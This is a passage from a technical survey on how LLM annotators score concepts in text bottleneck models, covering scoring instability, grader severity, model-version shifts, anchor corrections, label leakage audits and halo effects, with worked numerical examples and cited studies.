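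Giving GPT-5 thirty scored examples raised its accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52%, but on the worst drawings only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical language from the prompt made the scores less accurate overall. If a concept's scores are similarly compressed into a narrow range, a prediction layer trained on them can partly compensate by giving them a larger weight, but it cannot recover the difference between a 4 and a 5 once the annotator has recorded both as 4.

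### When "uncertain" and "not mentioned" both become 0

The Text Bottleneck Model avoids long scales but loses information in another way, because it records 0 both for vague or mixed remarks and for silence. Suppose reviews that never mention the service average 4.2 stars, reviews with mixed remarks about it average 3.2, and silence is three times as common. The best single prediction for a score of 0 is then

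0.75 × 4.2 + 0.25 × 3.2 = 3.95,

which is 0.25 stars too low for the silent reviews and 0.75 too high for the mixed ones. A linear layer is more restricted still, since its prediction for 0 must lie halfway between its predictions for −1 and +1. Recording separately whether the review mentions the service, and what it says if so, would remove both restrictions.

The share of texts affected can be large and depends on the definition. Under one definition of protest, Gemma labelled 9.1% of the texts "included" and 63.2% "indeterminate", often because news reports omit facts that the definition requires, such as crowd size. A pipeline that turned these answers into yes or no could count between 9.1% and 72.3% of the texts as describing a protest, depending on how it treated the indeterminate ones.

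### Repeating the same call

Language models choose each word at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how much the choice varies. At temperature 0 a model should always pick the most probable word, although differences in hardware and rounding can still change the result.

Nakamura and colleagues ran each of seven open models ten times at temperature 1 and counted the texts whose label changed at least once. For GPT-OSS-20B, the label changed on 11% of the texts on which the human coders agreed and 41% of those on which they disagreed. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 1% and 2%. Repeating a call can therefore help find ambiguous texts with some models, but others almost always give the same answer, even when the text is ambiguous.

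When Mamaev and colleagues repeated some prompts with Claude Sonnet 5, 12.2% of its labels for assassination changed. Paraphrasing the prompts had changed 12.1%, so most of that apparent sensitivity to wording may be ordinary variation between runs. For protest, repetition changed 5.0% of labels and paraphrasing changed 12.0%. The repeated samples were small, totaling only 182 labels across both concepts.

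Some researchers use repetition as a filter. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 label concepts in reviews twice at temperature 0.7 and kept only the labels on which both runs agreed. This removes unstable labels but keeps mistakes that the model makes every time. The filter may also leave too few difficult texts in the training set.

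### How severely different models score

The most thorough experiment on repeated calls and changes of model tested essay graders, not concept bottlenecks. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, preregistered the hypotheses and analyses, then had 12 models from four providers score 2,377 essays, usually three times each. Including additional tests, the audit took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

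Of the essays, 977 were written in Portuguese as practice for Brazil's national secondary school exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The other 1,400 were English essays that two trained raters had already scored. The Brazilian exam's total score resembles the output of a bottleneck with five concept scores and equal, fixed weights, but the exam's rubric defines that total, so there is no separate task label to predict.

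Severity is how far a rater's scores lie, on average, from a reference. On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points higher than the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points lower, a difference of 219 points out of 1,000. The reference came from essay-correction websites that do not identify their raters, so its own severity is uncertain, but the gap between the models doesn't depend on the reference. On the English essays, the models' average scores spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained raters differed by about 1%.

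The models' correlations with human scores did not reveal their severity, because adding the same number to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. All twelve correlations were between 0.47 and 0.56. Sunkavalli also tested whether correcting for severity would change which models agreed best with people, and found no changes larger than chance could produce. Severity matters when a score has an absolute meaning or is compared with a fixed threshold, but much less when scores are used only to rank essays.

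Paraphrasing the rubric barely changed the models' ranking by severity in Portuguese, with a Kendall's tau of 0.89 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). It changed the ranking more in English, where tau was 0.56, though the models still differed widely in severity. Asking for one overall score instead of five also changed severity, by different amounts for different models. A correction measured with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

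How severely the models score can also depend on the quality of the essay. On the Brazilian essays, the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this is a statistical artefact, since the essays with the highest human scores include some that the human raters overrated. To avoid it, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the models' scores with the other rater's. The compression of scores toward the middle remained in two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in one and reversed in the other.

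### Changes of model version

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models in which one could replace the other as an upgrade. In all five, switching models changed the average score on the Brazilian essays by more than chance would explain.

| Change of model | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
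| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet upgrades moved scores in opposite directions, so the effect of one upgrade does not predict the effect of the next. Agreement with human scores also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would shift. Monitoring agreement would therefore often reveal that a new version had changed the scores, but not in which direction or by how much. All the models ran on Amazon's hosting platform, whose own software may have contributed to the shifts. The provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 during the study, so that model has no English scores.

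### Why averaging stabilises scores without making them accurate

If a model scores each essay k times and takes the average, its expected squared error is

b² + d² + σ²/k,

where b is the model's severity, d² is its consistent disagreement with the reference about particular essays, and σ² is the variance between repeated calls. Averaging reduces only the last term.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error of 243 points with three calls per essay. If σ² equals the audit's average of 1,877, the error would be about 246 points with one call and 242 with infinitely many. Removing the model's severity of 189 points would reduce the three-call error to about 153 points.

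The usual measure of consistency hides this. It compares the variance between essays, σ²_essay, with the variance between calls:

φ(k) = σ²_essay / (σ²_essay + σ²/k).

Nine models reached a φ of 0.80 with a single call and the other three needed two calls, although most of them were far too severe. Lowering the temperature to 0 removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between calls but changed no model's average by more than 9 points. On three of the four English sets, even the best model's error was larger than the typical difference between the two trained raters.

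Combining different models can help more, because some of their errors cancel. In Nakamura and colleagues' political science tasks, taking the models' majority vote raised alpha with individual human coders by 0.07 on average. But combining models doesn't remove an error that most of them share. Eleven of the twelve essay-grading models scored below the human reference, and the average of all twelve would still be 88 points too low.

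### What anchor texts repaired

Anchors are texts that people have already scored. The simplest correction takes the average difference between the model's scores and the human scores on the anchors, and subtracts it from the model's scores. In a follow-up outside the registered plan, Sunkavalli tested this on 400 other essays. The typical error, averaged over the models, fell from 191 points to 167 with ten anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line between model and human scores reduced it to 154. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of scores did worse, at 178.

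The consequences were clearer at a pass mark of 600. Without correction, Amazon Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays when the reference passed them. With 100 anchors this fell to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% that the reference failed, so about a quarter of the decisions were still wrong. Anchors remove the average shift but leave the differences between the model's scores and the reference on individual essays.

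Anchors worked particularly well for changes of version. Using 100 anchors reduced the spurious 133-point fall between the two Sonnet versions to 0.1 points on average, and any single correction was usually off by no more than 13 points. Rescoring 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the fifth, a shift of 19 points, took about 100 essays to detect that reliably. In the same follow-up, scoring each competency in a separate call made the five scores depend less on one overall impression.

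A text bottleneck could use human-scored reviews in the same way, but each concept would need its own correction. For rare concepts, the developer would have to select reviews that mention them.

### How a constant shift passes through the prediction layer

Nobody in these studies retrained a prediction layer after a change of annotator, but arithmetic shows what would happen. Suppose a bottleneck scores food and service from 1 to 5 and predicts

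ŷ = 1.0 + 0.5 × food + 0.3 × service,

and a website recommends a restaurant if the prediction is at least 3.5. A review with 3 for food and 4 for service gets 1.0 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 3.7, which earns a recommendation. A new version of the annotator model then scores service one point lower on every review. The prediction drops to 3.4 and the recommendation disappears.

Shifting a score with weight w by δ changes every prediction by wδ. Here the change is −0.3, so the decision changes for every review whose old prediction lay between 3.5 and 3.8. The old and new service scores have a correlation of 1, so a developer who checked only the correlation would see no problem.

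Retraining on scores from the new version corrects the predictions. The weights stay the same and the constant rises from 1.0 to 1.3, which brings the example back to 3.7. Retraining can also undo a uniform stretch or compression of the scores. If an old score s becomes a + cs, with c nonzero, retraining can replace the weight w with w/c and subtract wa/c from the constant. The correction is exact only if the training method lets the weights and the constant adjust freely and there is enough labelled data.

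Retraining works less well if the shift varies from text to text, or if it pushes scores off the end of the scale so that a 1 and a 2 both become 1. It also fails if the training data mixes scores from both versions without recording which version produced each score. With the three-valued scores of the Text Bottleneck Model, a constant shift is hardly possible. A stricter annotator would instead change borderline reviews from +1 to 0 and leave clear praise at +1, and retraining the weight and constant could not separate those borderline reviews from the ones that deserved a 0.

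Even if retraining repairs the predictions perfectly, the concept score stays wrong. The retrained system still shows the user a service score of 3. If the user corrects it to 4, the prediction rises to 4.0, although the original system predicted 3.7 from the same facts. Using anchors to correct the service score before it reaches the old prediction layer restores both the score of 4 and the prediction of 3.7.

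## Audits of task-label information in concept scores

A concept score can predict the task label closely for two reasons. The concept may restate the label, so that even a correct score reveals the label. Or the concept may be distinct from the label, but the annotator model infers the label and bases the score partly on it. A developer should drop or rewrite a concept that restates the label, but keep a distinct concept and correct its scores.

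The two problems look alike in a table of scores and labels. Annotator A from the earlier example matches the label on 85% of reviews because it sometimes copies the label when it scores service. Perfectly accurate scores for "the reviewer was satisfied overall" might also match the label on 85% of reviews. If each answer is equally common, both sets of scores have a correlation of 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70 with the label. Human scores for the same concepts distinguish the two cases, because they would match the label on 85% of reviews for satisfaction but only 70% for service.

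Some cases are hard to classify even with human scores. In sarcasm detection, the concept "mock sincerity" is close to a definition of sarcasm but restates only part of the label. Someone who calls a cancelled flight "wonderful" is pretending to be pleased, but people can also be sarcastic through understatement, and a parody can feign sincerity without being sarcastic.

The Text Bottleneck Model's scoring prompt includes a hard case for a concept distinct from the task label. A disappointed buyer was "shocked at how poorly it worked", and the prompt's answer for build quality is "uncertain". By that standard, an annotator that answered "low" would be leaning towards the negative label, but a product that barely works may well be badly made. Only the response guide can settle how much inference to allow.

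### Label paraphrases in the Text Bottleneck Model

The developers' evaluation of the Text Bottleneck Model found that 15% of its concepts leaked the label, based on whether each concept's definition directly performed the task. This check could not detect a service score that leans towards the label, because the definition of service itself does not perform the task. The 15% is also an average over six datasets that differed widely. Concepts for the sentiment of poems had high rates of nearly every fault, while those for hate speech were mostly just redundant.

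A small share of such concepts can have a large effect, because the prediction layer can give one of them most of the weight. Of the five restaurant runs by Ludan and colleagues, the two with such concepts had mean squared errors of 0.29 and 0.36, while the other three had errors between 0.43 and 0.48. Five runs are too few to show that these concepts caused the difference, but a program that keeps whatever improves prediction will tend to keep them.

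The prompts also encourage paraphrases of the label. The prompt for inventing concepts describes good concepts as ones that "separate texts with one label from another", which a restatement of the label does best. A second prompt instructs GPT-4 to repair each new concept by checking six points, including whether the answers overlap and whether the question is leading, but not whether the concept restates the label. One worked example in that prompt repairs a concept called "review sentiment" by removing an overlapping answer, but the repaired question is still about the overall sentiment, which is the label in a sentiment task.

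Scoring a paraphrase can also be as hard as doing the original task. For fake news, the prompt includes the concept "Misleading Information", which covers false or misleading statements. To score it, GPT-4 has to more or less decide whether the article is fake, so the explanation is mainly GPT-4's own verdict labeled as a concept.

### Label overlap on ten tasks

Wang and colleagues measured label overlap on ten tasks, each with 1,000 texts split equally between two classes. They computed the absolute correlation between each concept's scores and the true labels, and called the concept a near-paraphrase if this exceeded 0.60. The Text Bottleneck Model had at least one near-paraphrase on four tasks. All four involve recognising a news topic and draw on the same collection of articles, so four out of ten may overstate how widespread the problem is.

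The extreme case was "mention of athlete or sports team", which had a correlation of 0.94 with the sports label. The table compares the balanced accuracy of single concepts and complete sets, and gives the number of concepts in brackets.

| Task | Single Text Bottleneck concept | That concept alone | All Text Bottleneck concepts | Features of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports news | "Mention of athlete or sports team" | 0.972 | 0.980 (2) | 0.885 (33) |
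| World news | "Global political and social issues" | 0.790 | 0.830 (4) | 0.810 (23) |
| Sarcasm | "Mock sincerity" | 0.713 | 0.705 (6) | 0.575 (15) |

On sports and sarcasm, the other concepts added almost nothing. A user who reads all six sarcasm scores might think the system relied on all six, when one alone would have predicted the label about as well.

The researchers also asked 38 paid raters, at least three per task, how much each concept revealed the answer, on a scale from 1 (roughly equal to the answer) to 5 (independent of it). The features of Wang and colleagues got higher average ratings on all ten tasks, with the largest gaps on world news (2.17 points) and sarcasm (1.93 points). Four of the six Text Bottleneck concepts for sarcasm got a rating of 1: "mock sincerity", "subtle irony", "exaggerated emotional tone" and "emotional inconsistency".

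These ratings seem to mix whether a concept restates the label with whether it is strong evidence for the label. "Subtle irony" nearly restates sarcasm, but an exaggerated tone is also common in sincere complaints and praise. Raters may have marked down exaggerated tone because it is a strong clue to sarcasm. The top rating goes to concepts that are independent of the answer, which would include a concept with no bearing on the task. A low rating is therefore a reason to check a concept's definition, but not a sufficient reason to remove the concept.

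### Does a high correlation prove a paraphrase?

A concept's correlation with the label doesn't show whether the concept restates the label, because two things can occur together without meaning the same thing. The highest correlation among the features of Wang and colleagues was 0.59, for a search pattern that detects a standard biographical template in loan applications. The template is boilerplate, so it can hardly restate an application's outcome, but the pattern would have counted as a near-paraphrase under the rule if its correlation had been 0.02 higher.

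A low correlation doesn't rule out a paraphrase either. For a yes/no score on balanced data, a balanced accuracy of 0.713 implies a correlation of about 0.43 if the concept is present in half of the texts, and at most 0.52 if it is rarer or more common. The 0.60 rule would therefore miss "Mock sincerity" despite its rating. The correlation depends on both the concept's meaning and how well the annotator model performs the task. If a model is poor at detecting sarcasm, even the question "Is the author being sarcastic?" will produce a low correlation.

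Wang and colleagues' third measure avoids this dependence by comparing definitions. An embedding model turns the concept's description and the label question into vectors, and the measure is the similarity between them. But two sentences can have similar vectors because they share a topic, so this measure too is only a rough guide to whether they mean the same thing.

A better check uses texts on which the concept and the label should differ. For example, an article about a football club's share price mentions a sports team but is business news. If the annotator outputs "yes" for such articles, it is applying the concept as written, and the near-perfect correlation arises because the dataset contains few of them. If it outputs "no", it is scoring whether the article is sports news instead of whether it mentions a sports team.

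Some evidence supports the second explanation. None of the Text Bottleneck concepts passed Wang and colleagues' agreement screen, so DeepSeek and gpt-4o-mini must have disagreed fairly often about whether an article mentioned an athlete or a team, which is surprising for such a simple question. gpt-4o-mini may have answered according to the article's topic while DeepSeek followed its wording. If so, the best-known example of a label paraphrase is partly a distinct concept whose scores are biased towards the label.

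### Matched pairs and residual gain

Wang and colleagues try to avoid paraphrases in how they propose and select features. They show the proposing model pairs of texts that have opposite labels but are only moderately similar, because nearly identical texts would differ only in trivial details and very different ones would have too little in common for a useful comparison. If both articles in a pair discuss the same company, the model has to find a specific difference, such as a product launch in one and a quarterly loss in the other. They also ask for features that cover texts the existing ones miss.

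The program then selects features by residual gain, which is how much a candidate improves held-out accuracy when added to the features already chosen. Suppose the current features reach a balanced accuracy of 0.80. A candidate that reaches 0.78 alone but repeats their information might raise the total only to 0.801, while a candidate that reaches only 0.56 alone might raise it to 0.82, so the program selects the second candidate. Once the program has selected a paraphrase of the label, another paraphrase would add almost nothing.

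Residual gain does not exclude the first paraphrase of the label, however, because when the list is empty, no concept adds more than the label itself. The Text Bottleneck Model also accepts a concept only if it improves on the existing ones, and on sports news this rule kept the paraphrase and left little for other concepts to add. The difference between the two methods therefore probably comes from the matched pairs, the requirement to write mechanical rules, and the agreement screen. Wang and colleagues had also planned to limit correlation with the label, but they disabled that limit to test whether the rest of the design was enough.

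The method mainly guards against paraphrases, since selection by accuracy can still favour scores that lean towards the label. Rules applied by a language model can have this problem, but search patterns do not, because a pattern for a final score matches text without inferring the article's topic.

On average, the features predicted as well as the Text Bottleneck concepts (0.708 against 0.707), but they did considerably worse on some tasks. On sarcasm, a classifier that used unnamed directions in a text embedding reached a balanced accuracy of 0.750, so the texts contain much more evidence of sarcasm than the fifteen features captured. Removing label information accounts for only part of the loss in performance, because the features also had to be clear enough for two models to apply in the same way.

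The explanations are also longer, because the typical task needed about 21 features, compared with six concepts for the Text Bottleneck Model. Finding the features cost $5 to $15 and took three to ten hours per dataset, while the Text Bottleneck Model cost $1 to $2.

### Comparing texts with the same human score

An auditor can test whether a model's scores for a distinct concept are biased towards the task label by applying the conditional leakage measure with human scores in place of the true concept. People score a sample of texts without seeing the label, and the auditor checks whether the model's score still predicts the label among texts with the same human score.

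Suppose people read 200 reviews and agree that none of them mentions the service. The annotator model should give all of them a 0, but it returns the following scores.

| Model's score for service | Reviews | Reviewers who recommend the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 60 | 48 (80%) |
| 0 | 140 | 56 (40%) |

These reviews do not mention the service, so the +1 scores cannot reflect a description of it. If the errors were random, about the same share of reviewers would recommend the restaurant in both rows. To check whether the gap is due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the model's scores among the 200 reviews several thousand times and recalculate the gap each time. With these numbers, shuffling would almost never produce a gap of 40 percentage points.

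The test does not detect biases that people share with the model, such as assuming from a glowing review that the waiter was good. Instructions to mark the phrase that supports each answer would help, because no phrase in the review would support that assumption.

### Coarse human labels as an innocent explanation

Human categories that are too broad can also produce a positive result. Suppose people mark 100 reviews as positive about service. Half of the reviewers call the service the best they have ever had, and 90% of them recommend the restaurant. The other half say the waiter was pleasant enough, and 70% of them recommend it. An annotator that scores service from 1 to 5 might correctly give the first half a 5 and the second half a 4. Its score then predicts the label within the "positive" group, although it measures only service.

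Using the same categories for people and the model reduces the problem but does not remove it. The human "uncertain" group may include both faint praise and faint complaints, especially if it also contains the texts on which people disagreed. A model that correctly separates the praise from the complaints will again appear to leak label information.

An auditor can test this explanation by having people rescore the texts in one group on a finer scale. If the model's score no longer predicts the label among texts with the same fine-grained human score, the broad categories were responsible for the link. If the link is as strong as before, the broad categories become a much less plausible explanation.

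A solution that takes less work is to start with texts that don't mention the concept, as in the table above, since texts that don't mention the service can't differ in how they describe it. In the restaurant reviews that Tan and colleagues used, people marked service as "unknown" in about 2,460 reviews and noise as "unknown" in about 4,020. A second reader should check a sample for passing remarks that the first reader missed, because a model would be right to take those remarks into account.

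### Accuracy beyond what the human scores allow

The surplus-accuracy test checks all the concepts at once by comparing the pipeline's accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the human scores. With only two yes/no concepts, the test requires one table.

| Human scores | Reviews | Recommend | Do not recommend | Correct if one guesses the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good food, good service | 400 | 360 | 40 | 360 |
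| Good food only | 200 | 120 | 80 | 120 |
| Good service only | 150 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Neither | 250 | 25 | 225 | 225 |

The best possible rule using the human scores is right on 795 of the 1,000 reviews, or 79.5%. If a pipeline with the same two concepts is right on 86%, its scores must contain information that the human scores lack, and this information must add at least 6.5 percentage points of accuracy. It could be leakage or finer detail about food and service.

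A result below 79.5% would not rule out leakage, because random errors can cancel out the accuracy gained from it. The test also cannot identify which concept is responsible for a leak. It is difficult to apply to long concept lists, because 30 concepts with three values each have about 200 trillion combinations, nearly all of which will be missing from the data. The auditor then has to train a classifier on the human scores, and if that classifier falls short of the best possible accuracy, the pipeline will appear to leak more than it does.

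The clearest surplus of task-label information so far comes from the knee x-ray experiment with single concepts. The researchers trained those concept scores together with the task, so the size of the surplus is weak evidence of how large it would be in a prompted annotator's scores.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that replacing 50 of the 143 concept scores in a label-free image bottleneck based on CLIP with reference values lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%. The same treatment raised accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3% in a bottleneck with yes/no concepts. The label-free model's prediction layer may have relied on information that the reference values lack. But the reference values also came from CLIP, not from people, and replacing a graded score with a fixed value may have disrupted the prediction layer by itself.

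### Shuffled and random concepts

A third approach is to replace the concepts with irrelevant or meaningless ones and test whether the system still works. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) built image bottlenecks from a list of Roman law terms and from a list of 2,500 random letter strings such as "yeoxs". On a task with 100 kinds of object, some of these bottlenecks were more than 85% accurate, and using a sensible list of concepts instead barely changed the accuracy.

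The network could predict labels from irrelevant concepts because both of its stages were linear. If x is the vector of image features, the concept stage computes W₁x and the prediction layer computes W₂W₁x. The product W₂W₁ is a single matrix, so with enough concepts the two stages can act as an ordinary linear classifier on the image features, whatever the concepts are called. When Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the concept stage, accuracy with irrelevant concepts fell by about 25 percentage points but remained far above the 1% expected from guessing, so the meaningless scores still contained a good deal of information about the label.

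This result doesn't carry over directly to prompted text pipelines. GPT-4 would probably answer "not applicable" if asked whether a restaurant review expresses "yeoxs", and a constant score can't predict anything. A more demanding test would use sensible questions that the reviews don't answer, such as how easy it was to park. If those scores predict star ratings, the annotator is inferring them from the review's overall tone.

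An auditor can also adapt shuffling to text by shuffling the model's service scores only among reviews with the same human score for service, then retraining the prediction layer. This keeps the scores' relationship with the human scores but removes any further connection with individual reviews. Shuffling across all reviews would destroy the useful information along with the leakage. If held-out accuracy drops, the original scores contained information beyond the human scores. As with the conditional test, that information may be finer detail about the service, so the auditor still has to rule out coarse labels as the explanation.

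### Label information that designers add

In CB-LLM, the label information in the training scores is deliberate. If sᵢ is the embedding model's score for concept i, the step that corrects it with the true label, called Automatic Concept Correction, replaces it with

sᵢ′ = sᵢ if sᵢ > 0 and concept i is on the list for the text's true class, and sᵢ′ = 0 otherwise.

The step can fix mistakes. An embedding model may score a complaint about bland food as similar to "Delicious food" because both concern food, and the correction sets that score to zero if the review is negative. But the correction doesn't depend on what the text says about the concept, so it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, as in the negative review that praises the lobster. It also cannot restore a concept that the embedding model missed.

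The lists don't justify such a strict rule. They come from prompting ChatGPT for features "often present" in a class, as described in *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), an earlier paper on the same system. A feature that is often present in positive reviews can also appear in negative ones, but the correction rules this out.

The correction changes what the training scores mean. Before it, a high score for "Amazing flavors" means that the review resembles that phrase; afterwards, it also means that the review is positive. Every non-zero score belongs to a concept from the true class, so any one of them reveals the label. Even nonsense words would reveal it if they were divided into one list per class and had some positive similarities with the texts.

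The system does not use the true label when it classifies a new text, so its accuracy is genuine. On Yelp reviews, the correction raised accuracy from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary fine-tuned model. The correction pushes the scores towards the label, but the smaller network doesn't reproduce the rule perfectly, so the scores aren't copies of the label. In an example from Sun and colleagues, the network activates "Amazing flavors" for a negative review that complains about prices but praises the lobster tails.

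As a result, users may see reasons that the text does not clearly support, as in these published explanations. One review calls a film occasionally funny, colourful and enjoyably overblown. The system's five main reasons for a positive prediction are clever humour, charming characters, exotic locations, a stellar cast and well-developed characters, but only the first has clear support in the text. For a restaurant review that praises the sushi and the helpful staff, one of the five reasons is "Great warranty and support". The embedding model may have caused some of these errors, but the correction could not have removed them, because all of these concepts suit a positive review.

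Workers in a study by Sun and colleagues preferred explanations with the correction to those without it. This is weak evidence that the scores are faithful, because the correction selects concepts that fit the label, and such concepts look convincing whether or not the review supports them.

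## Overall impressions that spread across concept scores

When people rate something on several attributes, their general impression tends to raise or lower all the ratings. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which Edward Thorndike described in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). A teacher who admires an essay may mark its spelling too generously. The annotator model in a text bottleneck can make the same error, because it reads the whole review before it scores the service.

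Halo matters most in a bottleneck when the overall impression is close to the task label. If the label is a restaurant review's star rating, the overall impression is nearly the same as the label, so halo makes every concept score a partial copy of it. This causes both task leakage and inter-concept leakage. If the label were whether the restaurant serves Italian food, the scores would still be wrong but would reveal little about the label.

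Suppose a reviewer calls the pasta superb, complains that the waiter forgot the drinks, doesn't mention the noise, and gives four stars.

| Concept | Faithful score | Score with halo |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1 | +1 |
| Service | −1 | 0 |
| Quietness | 0 | +1 |

If the prediction layer computes

ŷ = 3 + 0.7 × food + 0.5 × service + 0.3 × quietness,

the faithful scores predict 3.2 stars and the scores with halo predict 4.0. The second prediction is exactly right, although two of the three scores behind it are wrong. A user who corrects both of them makes the prediction worse.

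### Measuring halo

An annotator could make the same two mistakes by chance, so halo can only be detected as a pattern across many texts. Correlated scores alone do not establish it, because real attributes are also correlated. For example, people who write grammatically often organise their arguments well. In the essay-grading audit by Sunkavalli, the average raw correlation among the five competency scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across the language models and was 0.64 for the human reference.

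Sunkavalli therefore removed the effects of essay quality, grader severity and the difficulty of each competency before looking for halo. The method, a many-facet Rasch model, describes how likely a grader is to give one score category rather than the one below it:

log(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k.

Here P_k is the probability of category k, θ is the quality of the essay, α is the grader's severity, δ is the difficulty of the competency, ρ is any shift in that round of scoring, and τ_k is how hard it is to move up from category k−1 to k. These values give an expected score for each competency. The residual is the actual score minus the expected score, divided by the score's standard deviation.

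Halo is the tendency of a grader's residuals (the given scores minus the expected scores) for different competencies to rise and fall together across essays. For example, if the expected scores for grammar and argument are both 120 and a grader gives 160 for each, both residuals are positive. Sunkavalli measured halo as the average correlation between residuals over all ten pairs of the five competencies.

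If one shared impression affects every score equally and causes all of this correlation, a halo of 0.26 means that the impression accounts for 26% of the residual variance. Its share grows when a prediction layer adds the scores, because independent errors partly cancel and shared ones do not. For K equally weighted scores with an average residual correlation of r, the impression's share of the variance in the summed error is

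Kr / [1 + (K − 1)r].

With r = 0.26, this is 64% for five concepts and 91% for thirty.

### Models compared with trained raters

Halo averaged 0.26 across the twelve models that graded the Brazilian essays, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon Nova 2 Lite. Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli decided to test whether the models' halo exceeded that of trained human raters by more than 0.10. The human raters averaged 0.148, so the models narrowly exceeded that margin.

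This comparison used different essays and criteria for the models and the people. The human figure also averaged two very different groups, with halo of at most 0.07 on one set of English essays and 0.26 on another. When Sunkavalli then had eleven of the models score the same traits of the same English essays as the trained raters, the result reversed.

| Essays | Halo of the models | Median model | Halo of the two trained raters |
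|---|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| English set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

One of the two human raters showed at least as much halo as any model. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved.

The human figures rose from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59 only because the second calculation included the models. This probably happened because the estimate of essay quality came from eleven models and only two people, so it mostly reflected the models' scores. A person who rated an essay higher overall than the models did would then have positive residuals on every trait, even if they had judged each trait on its merits. If so, the second comparison favoured the models.

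The method also misses any impression that all the models share, because it counts a shared impression as essay quality and removes it.

### When an overall grade predicts the separate ones

Correlation with human scores is a poor test for halo, because an annotator can correlate well by repeating its overall impression. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, demonstrated this with 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners. They asked three language models to score each of ten aspects in a separate call, and to give an overall score. The reference scores combined the ratings of the 12 most consistent of 80 trained raters.

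In the table below, the first number in each cell is the rank correlation between the reference for an aspect and the scores given for that aspect. The second is the correlation between the same reference and the overall scores. The human row uses one randomly chosen rater per essay.

| Grader | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.81 / 0.92 | 0.34 / 0.91 |
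| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.46 / 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.82 / 0.77 | 0.55 / 0.72 |
| One human rater | 0.74 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.76 | 0.70 / 0.75 |

For GPT-4.1 and the human raters, the overall score predicted each aspect better than the aspect's own score did. Qwen's overall and aspect scores predicted complexity and logicality about equally well, while Llama's aspect scores predicted those two aspects better than its overall score did.

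These figures reflect the reference more than they reflect halo in the models. The reference scores for the three aspects had correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 with the reference overall score, so any good overall score would predict them. The raters gave their overall score first, which may have encouraged halo in their aspect scores. GPT-4.1 cannot simply have copied its overall impression into its scores for willingness to communicate, or their agreement with the reference would have been much higher than 0.34.

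Bannò and colleagues propose comparing each aspect with the rest of the same essay. They put the scores for every aspect on a common scale and subtract the score for one aspect, zᵢ, from the essay's average, μ:

Δᵢ = μ − zᵢ.

A large positive Δᵢ marks a relative weakness, and a large negative Δᵢ marks a relative strength. If an annotator gives every aspect the same score as its overall impression, every Δᵢ is zero and the scores identify no relative strengths or weaknesses.

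GPT-4.1 reached an average F0.5 (a measure that penalises false alarms more than misses) of 33.7 for finding weaknesses, compared with 31.4 for a single human rater and about 12 for guessing. For strengths, it reached 32.0, compared with 34.6 for the human rater. The models' scores therefore contained some information about individual aspects, though two human raters together did better on average than any model. A bottleneck developer could use the same test to check whether an annotator notices that service was the weak point of an otherwise good meal.

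### One concept per call or all at once

Scoring all the concepts in one call can also produce halo, because the model generates each score with its earlier scores in context. Sunkavalli tested scoring each competency in a separate call, using 125 essays and six inexpensive models. This reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. It is the most direct evidence for separate calls, but it comes from a small follow-up outside the registered plan.

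Some of the reduction may not come from the model's opinion of the essay. The models answered with some randomness, and within one call a first score that is high by chance can raise the next four. Separate calls prevent this, but the model still reads the whole essay each time, which may explain the halo that remained. The Text Bottleneck Model already asks about one concept at a time, so one score can't influence the next, but the model still reads the whole text for each concept.

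Telling a model to keep the criteria apart may not be enough. *Multi-Crit* (2025) tested models that judge pairs of responses to prompts with images. Its joint prompt told them to analyse each criterion independently, but GPT-4o still did worse on every measure than with a separate call for each criterion. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had mixed results on open-ended tasks and did worse on reasoning tasks. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that moving a criterion to a different place in a joint prompt also changed its average score, by up to 0.80 points.

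Scoring each criterion in a separate call has a much less consistent effect on accuracy. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on nine datasets, once with one criterion per call and once with the whole rubric. Of the 27 comparisons, 16 showed equivalent accuracy to within five percentage points and seven were inconclusive. Using the whole rubric was significantly more accurate in two, both on learners' essays, by about six points, and significantly less accurate in two others, by about five points.

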